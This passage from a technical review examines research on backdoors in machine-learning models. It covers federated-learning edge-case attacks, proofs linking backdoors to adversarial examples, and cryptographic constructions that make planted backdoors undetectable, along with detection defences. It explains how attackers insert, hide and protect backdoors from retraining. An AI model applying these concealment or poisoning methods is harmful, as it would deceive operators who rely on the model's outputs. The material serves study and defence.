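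Less frequent attacks took longer to work, but the researchers report that even a very infrequent attacker gradually inserts the backdoor if training goes on long enough. In their graphs, backdoor accuracy ranges from roughly 50 to 80 percent across the different shares of malicious clients, and from roughly 10 to 80 percent across the fixed attack intervals. Most of the paper's runs last 500 rounds, so a client that appears every hundredth round contributes only five times. The lowest accuracies could reflect a backdoor that is still building up, or honest training that wears it away as fast as the attacker rebuilds it, and only a longer run could distinguish the two.

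Larger models were easier to attack. Wang and colleagues note that Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested, without evidence, that spare capacity helps a backdoor, and they tested the idea with one malicious client every ten rounds. In the plane classifier, they halved and doubled the width of the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. Doubling the width gives most of these layers about four times as many parameters. The backdoor was easier to insert in the wide version than in the standard one, and harder in the narrow version. For the tweets, they had the network represent each word as a list of 25, 50, 100 or 200 numbers. The backdoor was easy to insert with 100 or more numbers and harder with fewer. The smaller models were also less accurate on the main task, so an operator gains little by choosing one.

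### When honest clients have the rare inputs too

Giving some honest clients the same inputs with the correct labels directly tests how much the attack relies on rarity. Wang and colleagues did this on all five tasks. In one setting, the attacker kept half of the rare examples and about 2 percent of the honest clients shared the other half. In another, the attacker kept a tenth and about 5 percent of the honest clients shared the rest.

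Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that they used much more correct data for the Athens sentences. They spread 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a sentence with a flattering last word across the 80,000 clients. The attacker had 100 copies of a sentence with the same beginning and an unflattering last word.

On every task, the attack became less effective as honest clients received more of the rare examples. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that the attack is strongest when only the attacker has such inputs, and they believe that honest clients erase the backdoor by training on correctly labelled ones. This is the paper's best evidence for their explanation, because the inputs and the attacker's labels stay the same while the honest clients' data change. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker loses examples each time the honest clients gain some.

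The attack was still relatively strong with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. The reviewer who had asked about semantic backdoors found this surprising too, having expected a much lower backdoor accuracy, and asked Wang and colleagues whether the way the examples were spread among clients could explain it.

The two-parameter airplane-or-truck model suggests that a backdoor could survive even when some honest clients have the rare input with the right label. On the plane task, about four people, or 2 percent of the honest clients, do. Each takes part once in 20 rounds on average, so one of the four takes part about every five rounds, and the attacker every ten. Suppose each of them also has a tenth of the weight and trains w₂ all the way back to 0. The shared value then cycles between about −3.7, just after an attack, and −3.0, just before the next one. It stays below −2, so the model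 keeps classifying the plane as a truck. Honest clients with the right label take part twice as often as the attacker, but each removes only a tenth of the accumulated error.

With 5 percent of the honest clients, or ten people, one of them takes part about every second round. The value then moves between −2.1 and −1.3, and the model makes the mistake only briefly after each attack.

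## The argument that ruling out backdoors is as hard as ruling out adversarial examples

Experiments on five tasks show that an attacker can plant certain backdoors in certain models, but a better-built model might still resist them. Wang and colleagues therefore added a mathematical argument that applies to anyone who can alter a model's parameters, in federated learning or elsewhere. Suppose a model has an adversarial example, such as a photograph of a plane that it labels "truck" after a tiny change to the image. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small change to the model's parameters makes it answer "truck" for the unaltered photograph without changing its answers on the ordinary training data.

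They conclude that nobody can rule out backdoors in a model without first solving the problem of adversarial examples. The proof is sound apart from small errors, but it supports only a weaker conclusion.

### The theorem

The theorem is about fully connected networks. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers, its activations, by a matrix of weights W. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative results with zero, and the output goes to the next layer. Wang and colleagues assume that in every layer the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, is at most 1.

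They define the two weaknesses as follows.

- The network has ε-adversarial examples if, for every rare input in D_edge, some change shorter than ε makes the network give the attacker's label.
- A backdoor exists if some other set of weights would make the network give the correct label on every ordinary example in D and the attacker's label on every unaltered input in D_edge.

A backdoor can therefore "exist" in this sense for a perfectly honest model, because the definition only requires that suitable weights be possible.

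For a given layer, let a_i be the activations that reach it when the network processes input i, and let X be the matrix whose rows are the a_i for every example in D and D_edge. The theorem uses one property of X, its smallest singular value ρ. This is the length of the shortest vector you can get by adding up the rows of X with coefficients whose squares sum to 1. It is zero if one input's activations are a weighted sum of the others', and close to zero if they nearly are. Wang and colleagues assume that ρ is greater than zero, or equivalently that XXᵀ is invertible.

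Theorem 1 is that if the network has ε-adversarial examples, a backdoor exists that changes only this layer's weights, from W to W′, and

max ‖We_i‖ / ‖a_i − a_j‖ ≤ ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε√|D_edge| / ρ

Here e_i is the difference the adversarial change makes to the activations of rare input i, |D_edge| is the number of rare inputs, and the maximum runs over every pair of a rare input i and a clean input j. For example, with the 784 training pictures of Southwest planes, the upper bound is 28ε/ρ, since √784 = 28.

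### The proof

The idea is to make the chosen layer treat each rare input as if it were the adversarial version. The new weights have to satisfy

W′a_j = Wa_j for every clean input j

W′a_i = W(a_i + e_i) for every rare input i

All the other layers keep their weights. The layers after the chosen one receive the same numbers as before for a clean input, so the network's answer doesn't change. For an unaltered rare input they receive the numbers that the adversarial version used to produce, so the network gives the attacker's label. (If the original network was wrong about some clean input, the new one is wrong in the same way. To meet the definition exactly, the original has to be right about all of D.)

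Let Δ = W′ − W be the change in the weights. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which leaves a wrong sign in their equations but doesn't affect any length. Subtracting the old outputs from both conditions gives Δa_j = 0 for clean inputs and Δa_i = We_i for rare ones. In matrix form this is

ΔXᵀ = WE

where E has a column e_i for each rare input and a column of zeros for each clean one. The smallest solution is

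Δ = WE(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

Multiplying this on the right by Xᵀ gives back WE, so it is a solution. It is also the smallest. Any other solution can be written as Δ + N, and since both satisfy the equation, NXᵀ = 0, so every row of N is at right angles to all the activations. The rows of Δ are weighted sums of activations, so the rows of N are at right angles to them too. By Pythagoras' theorem, adding N can only make the change larger.

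The remaining step is to bound the three parts of Δ. The first, W, has norm at most 1 by assumption, and the last, (XXᵀ)⁻¹X, has norm exactly 1/ρ.

The middle part, E, depends on how much a small change to the picture has grown by the time it reaches the chosen layer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, gives the general rule: a layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the norm of its weight matrix, ReLU cannot increase the distance, and the factors of successive layers multiply. If every norm is at most 1, the change never grows, so each e_i is shorter than ε. The squared entries of E then sum to at most ε²|D_edge|, whose square root is ε√|D_edge|. Multiplying the three bounds gives the upper bound in the theorem.

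Ordinary training doesn't keep the norms below 1. Without that assumption, the upper bound has to be multiplied by the norm of every layer up to and including the chosen one. Five layers, each with a norm of 2, would make the bound 32 times larger.

The theorem measures the change by its spectral norm, but clipping uses the ordinary length of an update, which for a matrix is called the Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm can be much larger. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, for example, has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. The same upper bound holds for both norms, because the Frobenius norm of a product is at most the Frobenius norm of one factor times the spectral norms of the others, and the proof already uses the Frobenius norm for E. Since no other layer changes, ε√|D_edge|/ρ is also an upper bound on the distance between the two models as the server would measure it.

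The lower bound comes from subtracting the equation for a clean input from the equation for a rare one, which gives Δ(a_i − a_j) = We_i. Since Δ maps a vector of length ‖a_i − a_j‖ to one of length ‖We_i‖, its norm is at least ‖We_i‖ / ‖a_i − a_j‖.

### An example with two weights

Suppose a layer with weights W = (1, 0) receives two numbers and returns one. A clean input has activations (1, 0), and a rare input has activations (cos θ, sin θ), which have the same length but point θ degrees away. The adversarial version of the rare input adds 0.1 to the first activation, which raises the layer's output by 0.1. The attacker wants the same rise on the unaltered rare input without changing the output on the clean one.

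Changing the first weight would change the output on the clean input, so only the second weight can change. It has to change by 0.1 / sin θ.

| Angle θ | sin θ | Lower bound | Smallest change | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 0.071 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30° | 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.2 | 0.273 |
| 5.7° | 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 1.41 |

Changing the weight by 0.1 is enough when the rare input has nothing in common with the clean one, but the change has to be ten times as large when the two are nearly alike, because almost any adjustment that affects one also affects the other. Wang and colleagues say that the lower bound "indirectly" justifies their choice of edge cases, since this construction stops working when a rare input is almost identical to a clean one.

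The table uses the lower bound from their proof, which is the correct version. The numerator in the printed theorem is the layer's whole output on the adversarial version instead of the change in output. At 30 degrees, the printed numerator would make the lower bound about 2.06, which is larger than the upper bound and ten times the change actually needed.

With many clean inputs, a rare input has to differ from every weighted sum of them, not just from each one. For a single rare input, the smallest change is the length of the required change in output divided by the distance from the rare activations to the nearest weighted sum of clean ones. The theorem does not involve the probability of an input, so a rare photograph whose activations are a mixture of those of ordinary photographs would still need a large change.

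The upper bound can also be far too high. Suppose a layer receives three numbers, and the clean data include two almost identical pictures, with activations (1, 0, 0) and roughly (1, 0.01, 0). The rare input has activations (0, 0, 1). As before, an attacker can raise its output by 0.1 by changing the third weight by 0.1. But the two similar clean pictures reduce ρ to about 0.007, so the upper bound is about 14. If the two pictures were identical, ρ would be zero and the theorem would not apply, although the attack would be no harder.

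### How wide the layer has to be

For ρ to be greater than zero, the chosen layer must receive at least as many numbers as there are examples in D and D_edge together. If the layer receives only two numbers, for instance, the activations of three examples can't be linearly independent.

The networks in the experiments by Wang and colleagues are far from meeting this condition. Their plane classifier, VGG-9, has one fully connected layer, which receives 512 numbers, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Their tweet classifier passes 200 numbers to its last layer and has 389,600 training tweets. The other layers of VGG-9 are convolutional and apply the same few weights at every position in the picture. The proof requires an attacker to choose each entry of the matrix separately, which these shared weights prevent.

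A reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues raised a related objection. The activations of real networks tend to be highly correlated, and their rank (the number of independent directions) tends to be much lower than the number of activations. The reviewer asked whether this makes the upper bound vacuous.

In response, the researchers tested a fully connected network of width 2,000, trained on MNIST digits, with 1,000 randomly chosen images. The raw images, with 784 pixels each, had a rank of only 574, but the first-layer activations had the full rank of 1,000, so XXᵀ was invertible.

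This shows that a wide layer can make correlated pictures independent. However, the test used half as many images as the layer had units. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and with all of them the assumption would fail at that width. The full rank of 1,000 also means only that ρ isn't zero. Strongly correlated activations could still make ρ so small that the upper bound would be too large to be useful.

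A narrow network may still be vulnerable even though the assumption fails for it. The proof keeps the layer's output exactly the same on every clean example, but an attacker only needs the network's final answers to stay mostly right. The backdoors that Wang and colleagues planted in VGG-9 are evidence that meeting this weaker requirement is often enough, though the theorem doesn't explain that experimental result.

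### What follows for a defence

If ρ is greater than zero, a backdoor exists whether or not the network has adversarial examples, because the equation ΔXᵀ = B has a solution for any matrix B. The layer can therefore produce any outputs on the listed examples. For instance, an attacker could give every Southwest plane the output that a real truck produces. Any network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels on its data has backdoors in this sense, and Wang and colleagues remark that backdoors seem unavoidable in high-capacity models.

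Adversarial examples add the bound on size, which is the part that matters for the dispute over clipping. The activations of a real truck may be far from those of a plane, while those of an adversarial version are at most ε away. If the truck's were 10 away and ε were 0.1, using the adversarial version would make the upper bound 100 times smaller.

Still, a malicious client may not be able to reach a nearby backdoored model. To calculate Δ, the attacker would need the activations of every client's data, which it doesn't have. Averaging would also dilute the change, so a client with a weight of one hundredth would have to send 100Δ or spread the change over many rounds. The theorem also doesn't address whether the server would notice, but Wang and colleagues have separate results on that question.

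In their introduction, Wang and colleagues state the theorem informally and leave out these distinctions, writing that a model with adversarial examples "will be vulnerable" to backdoor attacks during training. The NeurIPS meta-review of their paper repeats this reading. The formal theorem is that suitable weights exist within a certain distance, under an assumption about the width of a layer.

Their claim that defending against backdoors is "at least as hard" as defending against adversarial examples is sound for one kind of defence, which proves that no backdoor lies nearby. Suppose someone proved that no change of length 1 or less to a layer could give a particular rare input the attacker's label without changing the clean answers. By Theorem 1, any adversarial change to that input shorter than ρ (about 0.37 in the 30-degree example) would produce such a backdoor, so no such adversarial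 change exists. Anyone who can certify the absence of backdoors can therefore also certify robustness to adversarial examples, at least up to some distance.

Most defences try to stop a client from moving the shared model to backdoored weights, rather than prove that no such weights exist. They can succeed even if the weights do exist. For example, Sun and colleagues stopped their attack on handwritten 7s by clipping updates, without making their network robust to adversarial examples.

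The converse doesn't hold either. A model with no adversarial examples near its inputs could still be close to a backdoored one, since an attacker may change several layers at once or find weights whose effect doesn't match that of any adversarial input.

### Adversarial robustness in 2026

Wang and colleagues called adversarial robustness a major open problem in 2020, and it still is. Altered pictures continue to fool commercial chatbots. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described a picture of a pizza as one of elephants. However, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such models performed substantially better under strong attack when given an image-reading component trained to resist altered pictures.

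The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for damaging changes to each training picture and trains the model on the altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures right, against 99.5 percent for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the figures were 78.8 and 91 percent. Both robust models did much worse under a standard set of four attacks. The comparison includes no models from after 2024, so it may miss some recent progress.

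These scores come from particular attacks, and a better attack could lower them. Brau and colleagues describe how defences have repeatedly worked against known attacks until someone found a stronger or better-tuned one. Adversarial training can fail this way because its search for the worst change to each picture is only approximate.

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain length can alter the model's answer. Finding the exact limit for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it is infeasible in practice for large networks. One method that takes less computation is to build the network so that its scores can't change faster than its input, the same property that Wang and colleagues assume when they limit every layer's norm to 1. The certified length is then the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. If "airplane" scores 3.4 and the runner-up scores 2.0, no change shorter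 than about 0.99 can alter the answer. The ε in Theorem 1 therefore can't be smaller than this length, so a network with wider gaps has a larger upper bound on the distance to its nearest backdoor, though the backdoor could still be closer than that bound.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far for certificates of this kind, with networks of up to two billion parameters. The table lists them beside Bunzel's figures for adversarial training. The last column shows the share of test images that the model classified correctly and whose classification either stayed correct under the attacks or was certified.

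| Data | Permitted change | Evidence | Correct, unaltered | Correct and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each number in the picture | Attacks | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 for each number in the picture | Attacks | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 36/255 | Proof | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 108/255 | Proof | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Total length 36/255 | Proof | 57.0% | 41.2% |
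| ImageNet | Total length 1 | Proof | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The proofs cover much smaller changes than the attacks make. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a change with a total length of about 1.74, roughly 12 times the 36/255 in the third row. Hu and colleagues kept getting better ImageNet results as their networks grew, so the gap may narrow. But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. The attention mechanism in a standard transformer has no fixed limit on how fast its output can change with its input.

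Even a perfect certificate would not rule out backdoors, because it guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout the certified region. If an attacker has trained a certified network to classify Southwest planes as trucks, the certificate guarantees that the network will still classify the plane as a truck after small changes to the photograph.

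## The argument that a planted backdoor cannot be found by computation

An operator who can't prove that no backdoor lies near a model might still search the finished model for one. Wang and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to fail. Their Proposition 1 is that detecting backdoors is NP-hard, so a method that did it quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their Proposition 2 is that a search guided by gradients will almost certainly miss a backdoor confined to a tiny part of the input space. Neither proposition proves that a search would fail to find backdoors on natural rare inputs, and the proof of Proposition 2 contains an error. Cryptographers have since proved much stronger results, but for an attacker with more control than a federated client usually has.

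### A logic puzzle built into a network

Proposition 1 concerns a ReLU network f and a reference function g that gives the correct output for every input. Wang and colleagues count any input on which f and g differ as a backdoor, so checking for backdoors means checking whether f and g agree everywhere on [0,1]^n, the set of inputs made of n numbers between 0 and 1. In the proof, they show how to turn any instance of 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into a check of this kind.

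A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Each bracket is called a clause, and at least one of its three terms has to be true. Setting *a* to true and the other two variables to false works here. Three variables can be set in only eight ways, but 100 variables can be set in about 10³⁰. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

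In the network, each variable becomes an input x, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One layer computes two numbers from each input, max(2x − 1, 0) for the variable and max(1 − 2x, 0) for its negation. These are 1 and 0 if x is 1, and both are 0 if x is 0.5.

For each clause, the network adds up the three numbers that stand for its terms and caps the total at 1. ReLU units can do this by computing max(t, 0) − max(t − 1, 0) for a total of t. With m clauses whose capped totals are c₁ to c_m, the output is

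f = max(c₁ + … + c_m − (m − 1), 0)

For the two-clause formula, f is positive only if the capped totals add up to more than 1.

| Input (a, b, c) | c₁ | c₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The reference g is a network that always returns 0. If some choice satisfies the formula, f is 1 at the matching corner of the input space, so f and g differ there. The converse is harder to prove, because f might be positive between the corners even when no choice satisfies the formula.

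Wang and colleagues rule this out by rounding. Raising an input that is at least 0.5 to 1 increases the number for the variable and leaves the number for its negation at 0. Lowering an input that is below 0.5 to 0 increases the number for the negation and leaves the number for the variable at 0. Neither step can reduce any clause's total, so neither can reduce f. Rounding an input with a positive f therefore gives a corner with a positive f. All the totals at a corner are whole numbers, so f can be positive there only if every clause has a total of 1, which means that the corner satisfies the formula. The last row of the table, for example, rounds to (1, 0, 1), which makes both clauses true.

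The network is small, with 200 units in one layer and 800 in the next for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses. A fast way to compare f with g would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Wang and colleagues say that the idea of the construction isn't new and that the proposition may already be known.

### What the hardness result leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The networks in the proof encode logic formulas, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to check. Similarly, software regularly solves 3-SAT formulas with many thousands of variables that come from practical problems, because those formulas are not among the hardest. To hide a backdoor, an attacker would also need a way to produce networks that are hard to check and whose hidden input the attacker already knows, which the proposition does not provide.

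Exact equality with g is also the wrong test for an operator, who wants to know whether someone planted any of the network's errors. The CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues used mislabelled more than a fifth of the test pictures before anyone attacked it, so a few dozen labelled pictures would be enough to show that it differed from g even without a backdoor.

The argument also assumes that the defender has g. This strengthens the result in one respect, since the search stays hard even for someone who can look up every correct answer. But an operator who had g could use it instead of f. The operator could also compare f(x) with g(x) each time a user submitted an input x. This takes one evaluation of each function and would catch every planted error as it occurred, even if the backdoor was hard to find in advance.

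### A backdoor in a tiny region

For Proposition 2, Wang and colleagues compare two networks with a single unit each. Writing x̄ for the average of the n numbers in an input, the networks are

f(x) = max(x̄ − 1, 0) and g(x) = max(x̄ − 1/2, 0)

The average can't exceed 1, so f is 0 everywhere. The output of g is positive when the average is above 1/2. Where both outputs are 0, both gradients are 0 too. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input would change the output most. A search that starts at such a point therefore gets the same results from both networks, with no indication of which direction to move in.

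The next step in the proof is that, if inputs are uniformly distributed, the average reaches 1/2 with probability at most e^(−n/2). This is wrong because a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 1/2, so by symmetry the average of n such numbers is above 1/2 half the time. The two networks as printed therefore differ on half of all inputs, and ten random tests would miss the difference less than one time in a thousand.

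The error is easy to repair. The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average strays from its mean:

P(x̄ ≥ 1/2 + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

The printed bound uses t = 1/2, but a threshold of 1/2 gives t = 0. If g has a threshold of 3/4, then t is 1/4 and the probability is at most e^(−n/8). For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, this bound is e^(−384), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The networks still differ by 1/4 when every input number is 1. The error is in the July 2020 version of the paper. The conference version by Wang and colleagues describes the regions as having "vanishingly small" rather than "exponentially low" measure and leaves the proof to a supplement.

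With the higher threshold, the argument is sound for a defender who starts from random inputs and sees only outputs and their gradients, but it doesn't apply to one who reads the weights. The single unit in g has a positive weight for every input, so this defender can tell that its output is largest when every input is 1. Even a gradient search would succeed if it used the unit's value before the ReLU, since that value has the same nonzero gradient everywhere. The weights of a deep network are much harder to interpret, but the proof doesn't rely on that difficulty.

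Reviewers of the paper by Wang and colleagues doubted that the proposition described the paper's experiments. One asked how strong the assumption of uniformly distributed inputs was, and another asked whether the rare inputs in the experiments really had "exponentially small measure". They can't have, because a picture made of uniformly random numbers is coloured noise, and no user would photograph anything from a region with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁷. An edge-case backdoor is useful to an attacker only if people sometimes produce the inputs that trigger it, and a defender with enough data can find such inputs.

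### The cost of finding a rare input by sampling

Let p now be the total probability of all the inputs on which a backdoor acts, such as every photograph of a Southwest plane, rather than the probability of one photograph. The chance that N random inputs include none of them is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For a 95 percent chance of including at least one, e^(−pN) must be 0.05, so N is about 3/p.

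| Total probability p | Inputs needed for a 95% chance | Chance that 10,000 inputs include one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1% |

If one input in a million triggers the backdoor, a test set of ordinary size will almost certainly miss it. Three million labelled inputs are expensive, but the number needed grows only in proportion to 1/p, whereas the repaired Proposition 2 would require more inputs than anyone could ever collect.

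A defender who comes across a backdoored input may also fail to notice it. A model with 99 percent accuracy makes about 30,000 ordinary mistakes on three million inputs, and one plane labelled "truck" would not stand out among them. The defender needs several such planes, and some reason to group them together, before the pattern looks deliberate.

In federated learning, the server cannot sample users' inputs, but the clients can. If ten million phones each checked one new input a day, about ten of those inputs would trigger a backdoor with p = 10⁻⁶. The phones would still need correct labels to recognize the errors. Finding an edge-case backdoor by sampling therefore takes many labeled inputs, but it is not computationally infeasible.

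### Backdoors hidden with cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a way for an attacker to produce models that are hard to check, which Proposition 1 lacks. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model but secretly keeps a key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the model) can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one.

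One of their constructions works for any model and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The company builds the checking procedure into the network. The procedure treats most of the loan application as the message and a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the procedure overrides the model's decision.

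Forging a signature is infeasible, so nobody without the key can find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, someone who inspects the inside of the network may recognise the signature check, because the construction does not disguise it.

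Another construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign of Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

The vectors g_i and the numbers b_i are random, and training sets only the w_i. A dishonest trainer draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, in which g_i · k is close to a whole number plus a half for a secret vector k. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. For instance, if g_i · x + b_i is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If g_i · k is 3.5, adding k makes the sum 3.6 and the cosine −0.81. Every term changes sign, so the answer does too.

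To anyone without k, the g_i look like ordinary random vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing the g_i from such vectors is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use these problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. The attacker risks exposing k, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find k by subtracting one from the other.

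Neither construction is an edge-case backdoor, because both require the attacker to alter the input. The definition also rules out backdoors that act on a fixed fraction of ordinary inputs, even one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues note that backdoored inputs must have "vanishing density" among ordinary ones, since otherwise the altered model would be measurably less accurate.

The attacker in these results is also the trainer, who chooses the random numbers or adds parts to the network. In federated learning, the server sets the architecture and the starting weights. A client could try to use model replacement to send weights that contain such a backdoor, but the update would be large. The theorem guarantees only that the finished model looks honestly trained. A server that also has the previous version of the model, and perhaps the individual updates, has more evidence than the bank.

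Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a trainer can protect a backdoor from later training. By adding one layer, they turn any network into one that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every measure of error, so gradient descent never changes it. This would be easy to notice in federated learning, because the honest clients' training would also have no effect and the server would receive only updates of zero from them.

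Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that an attacker who only changes training data cannot make a backdoor undetectable in their sense, because known statistical tests can pick up traces of the false examples. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) studies this weaker attacker. It finds that, under certain assumptions, adversarial training reveals that some of the data are corrupt if the training set contains enough examples with the attacker's mark. If adversarial training detects no corruption, it can produce a classifier that resists the backdoor. However, these results apply to marked examples in a training set that the defender holds. A federated server has no such set, and some backdoors use unmarked inputs, such as photographs of Southwest planes.

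The bank could also demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program with random numbers the bank supplied. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes far more computation than the training. A federated server that demanded these proofs could stop clients from rewriting their updates, but it would not stop the black-box edge-case attack, which leaves the training program unchanged.

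### Models that no amount of computation can tell apart

These guarantees hold only against defenders with limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends them to defenders with unlimited computing power for a large class of deep networks. In its construction, the distributions of honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the distance were 0.001 and both kinds of model were equally likely, a defender with unlimited computing power and all the weights could identify which kind it had at most 50.05 percent of the time.

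The key lets its holder find pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find such a pair in polynomial time.

Honest models must therefore almost always contain such pairs too. Otherwise, a defender with unlimited time could distinguish backdoored models from honest ones by checking for a pair. The attacker adds no visible flaw to the model but knows where a flaw is. An edge-case backdoor is different, because an honestly trained model would usually recognise a Southwest plane. The result again assumes that the attacker is the trainer, and it concerns pairs of inputs with similar outputs, not a wrong label on a natural photograph.

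Work on this kind of concealment continues, for example in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters: Hiding Sparse Secrets in High Dimensions* (2026).

### Recognising a backdoored input when it arrives

An operator that can recognise the inputs that trigger a backdoor may not need to find the backdoor in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to an agreed class F.

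1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an honest function f.
2. Chance draws an input x* from D, which will be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender has a full description of the function it was given and can draw more inputs from D, but the only answers it can see are that function's.

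The trigger in this game is an ordinary, unmodified input, which makes the game closer to an edge-case backdoor than the bank example is. But the attacker doesn't choose the trigger, and the defender's chances depend on that. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 1 only on a random input, along with an input on which it outputs 0, and could only guess.

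With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor" and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of F. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, it is 3, since a line can separate three points in a triangle however they are labelled but can't do this for any four points.

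The winning strategy is to learn the honest function from small samples. The defender draws some inputs, records the outputs of the function it received, and uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and reports a backdoor if most predictions differ from the function's actual output.

Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. With samples of about 100,000 inputs, a known learning method gets the honest answer wrong on at most 1 percent of inputs on average, and at most a tenth of the samples include an input on which f and f* differ, so most of the votes will be right. Larger samples would improve the predictions but would include more of the attacker's answers.

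The guarantee disappears when d × ε is large. If the functions can label d inputs in every possible way, the attacker can choose a D that produces only those inputs and change the answer on x* alone. The other answers then give no information about the correct answer on x*. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions in the millions, so for a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the formula may guarantee nothing better than a guess.

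Limited computing time makes the defender's position worse. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can win efficiently in any class that is efficiently learnable, and in some that are not. For general circuits of polynomial size, no efficient defence exists if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size a rewritten program came from. Some restricted models, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the defence takes only as long as evaluating one tree if inputs are uniformly distributed.

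An edge-case attacker chooses the trigger, which the game forbids. The defender's predictor in the example can be wrong on 1 percent of inputs, and an attacker who picks rare inputs is likely to pick from that 1 percent. The positive theorem therefore gives no assurance against edge-case backdoors. The negative theorem doesn't show that a client can plant an undetectable backdoor either, because its attacker may replace the whole function with an obfuscated one, while a client can only send updates that the server averages with others.

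### Detection without knowing the attack

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) consider a defender who knows nothing about how the attacker works. They distinguish between deciding whether a model has a backdoor and deciding whether a particular input triggers one. In both cases, the defender typically has a small set of clean inputs for comparison.

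They treat detection as a statistical test between two hypotheses, honest and backdoored, and prove that no test can work against every attacker unless the number of possible inputs is very small. The result doesn't rest on a cryptographic assumption. Intuitively, a few clean examples are compatible with many correct functions, so what looks like a planted error under one function is the right answer under another.

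The theorem also applies to natural rare inputs and to federated learning. But it rules out only a universal detector. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific scenarios, and that every detector relies on assumptions about the attacker, whether stated or not. A server operator who expects edge-case backdoors is already making one such assumption, and may also know how many clients could be malicious and how large their updates can be.

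### Removing a backdoor without finding it

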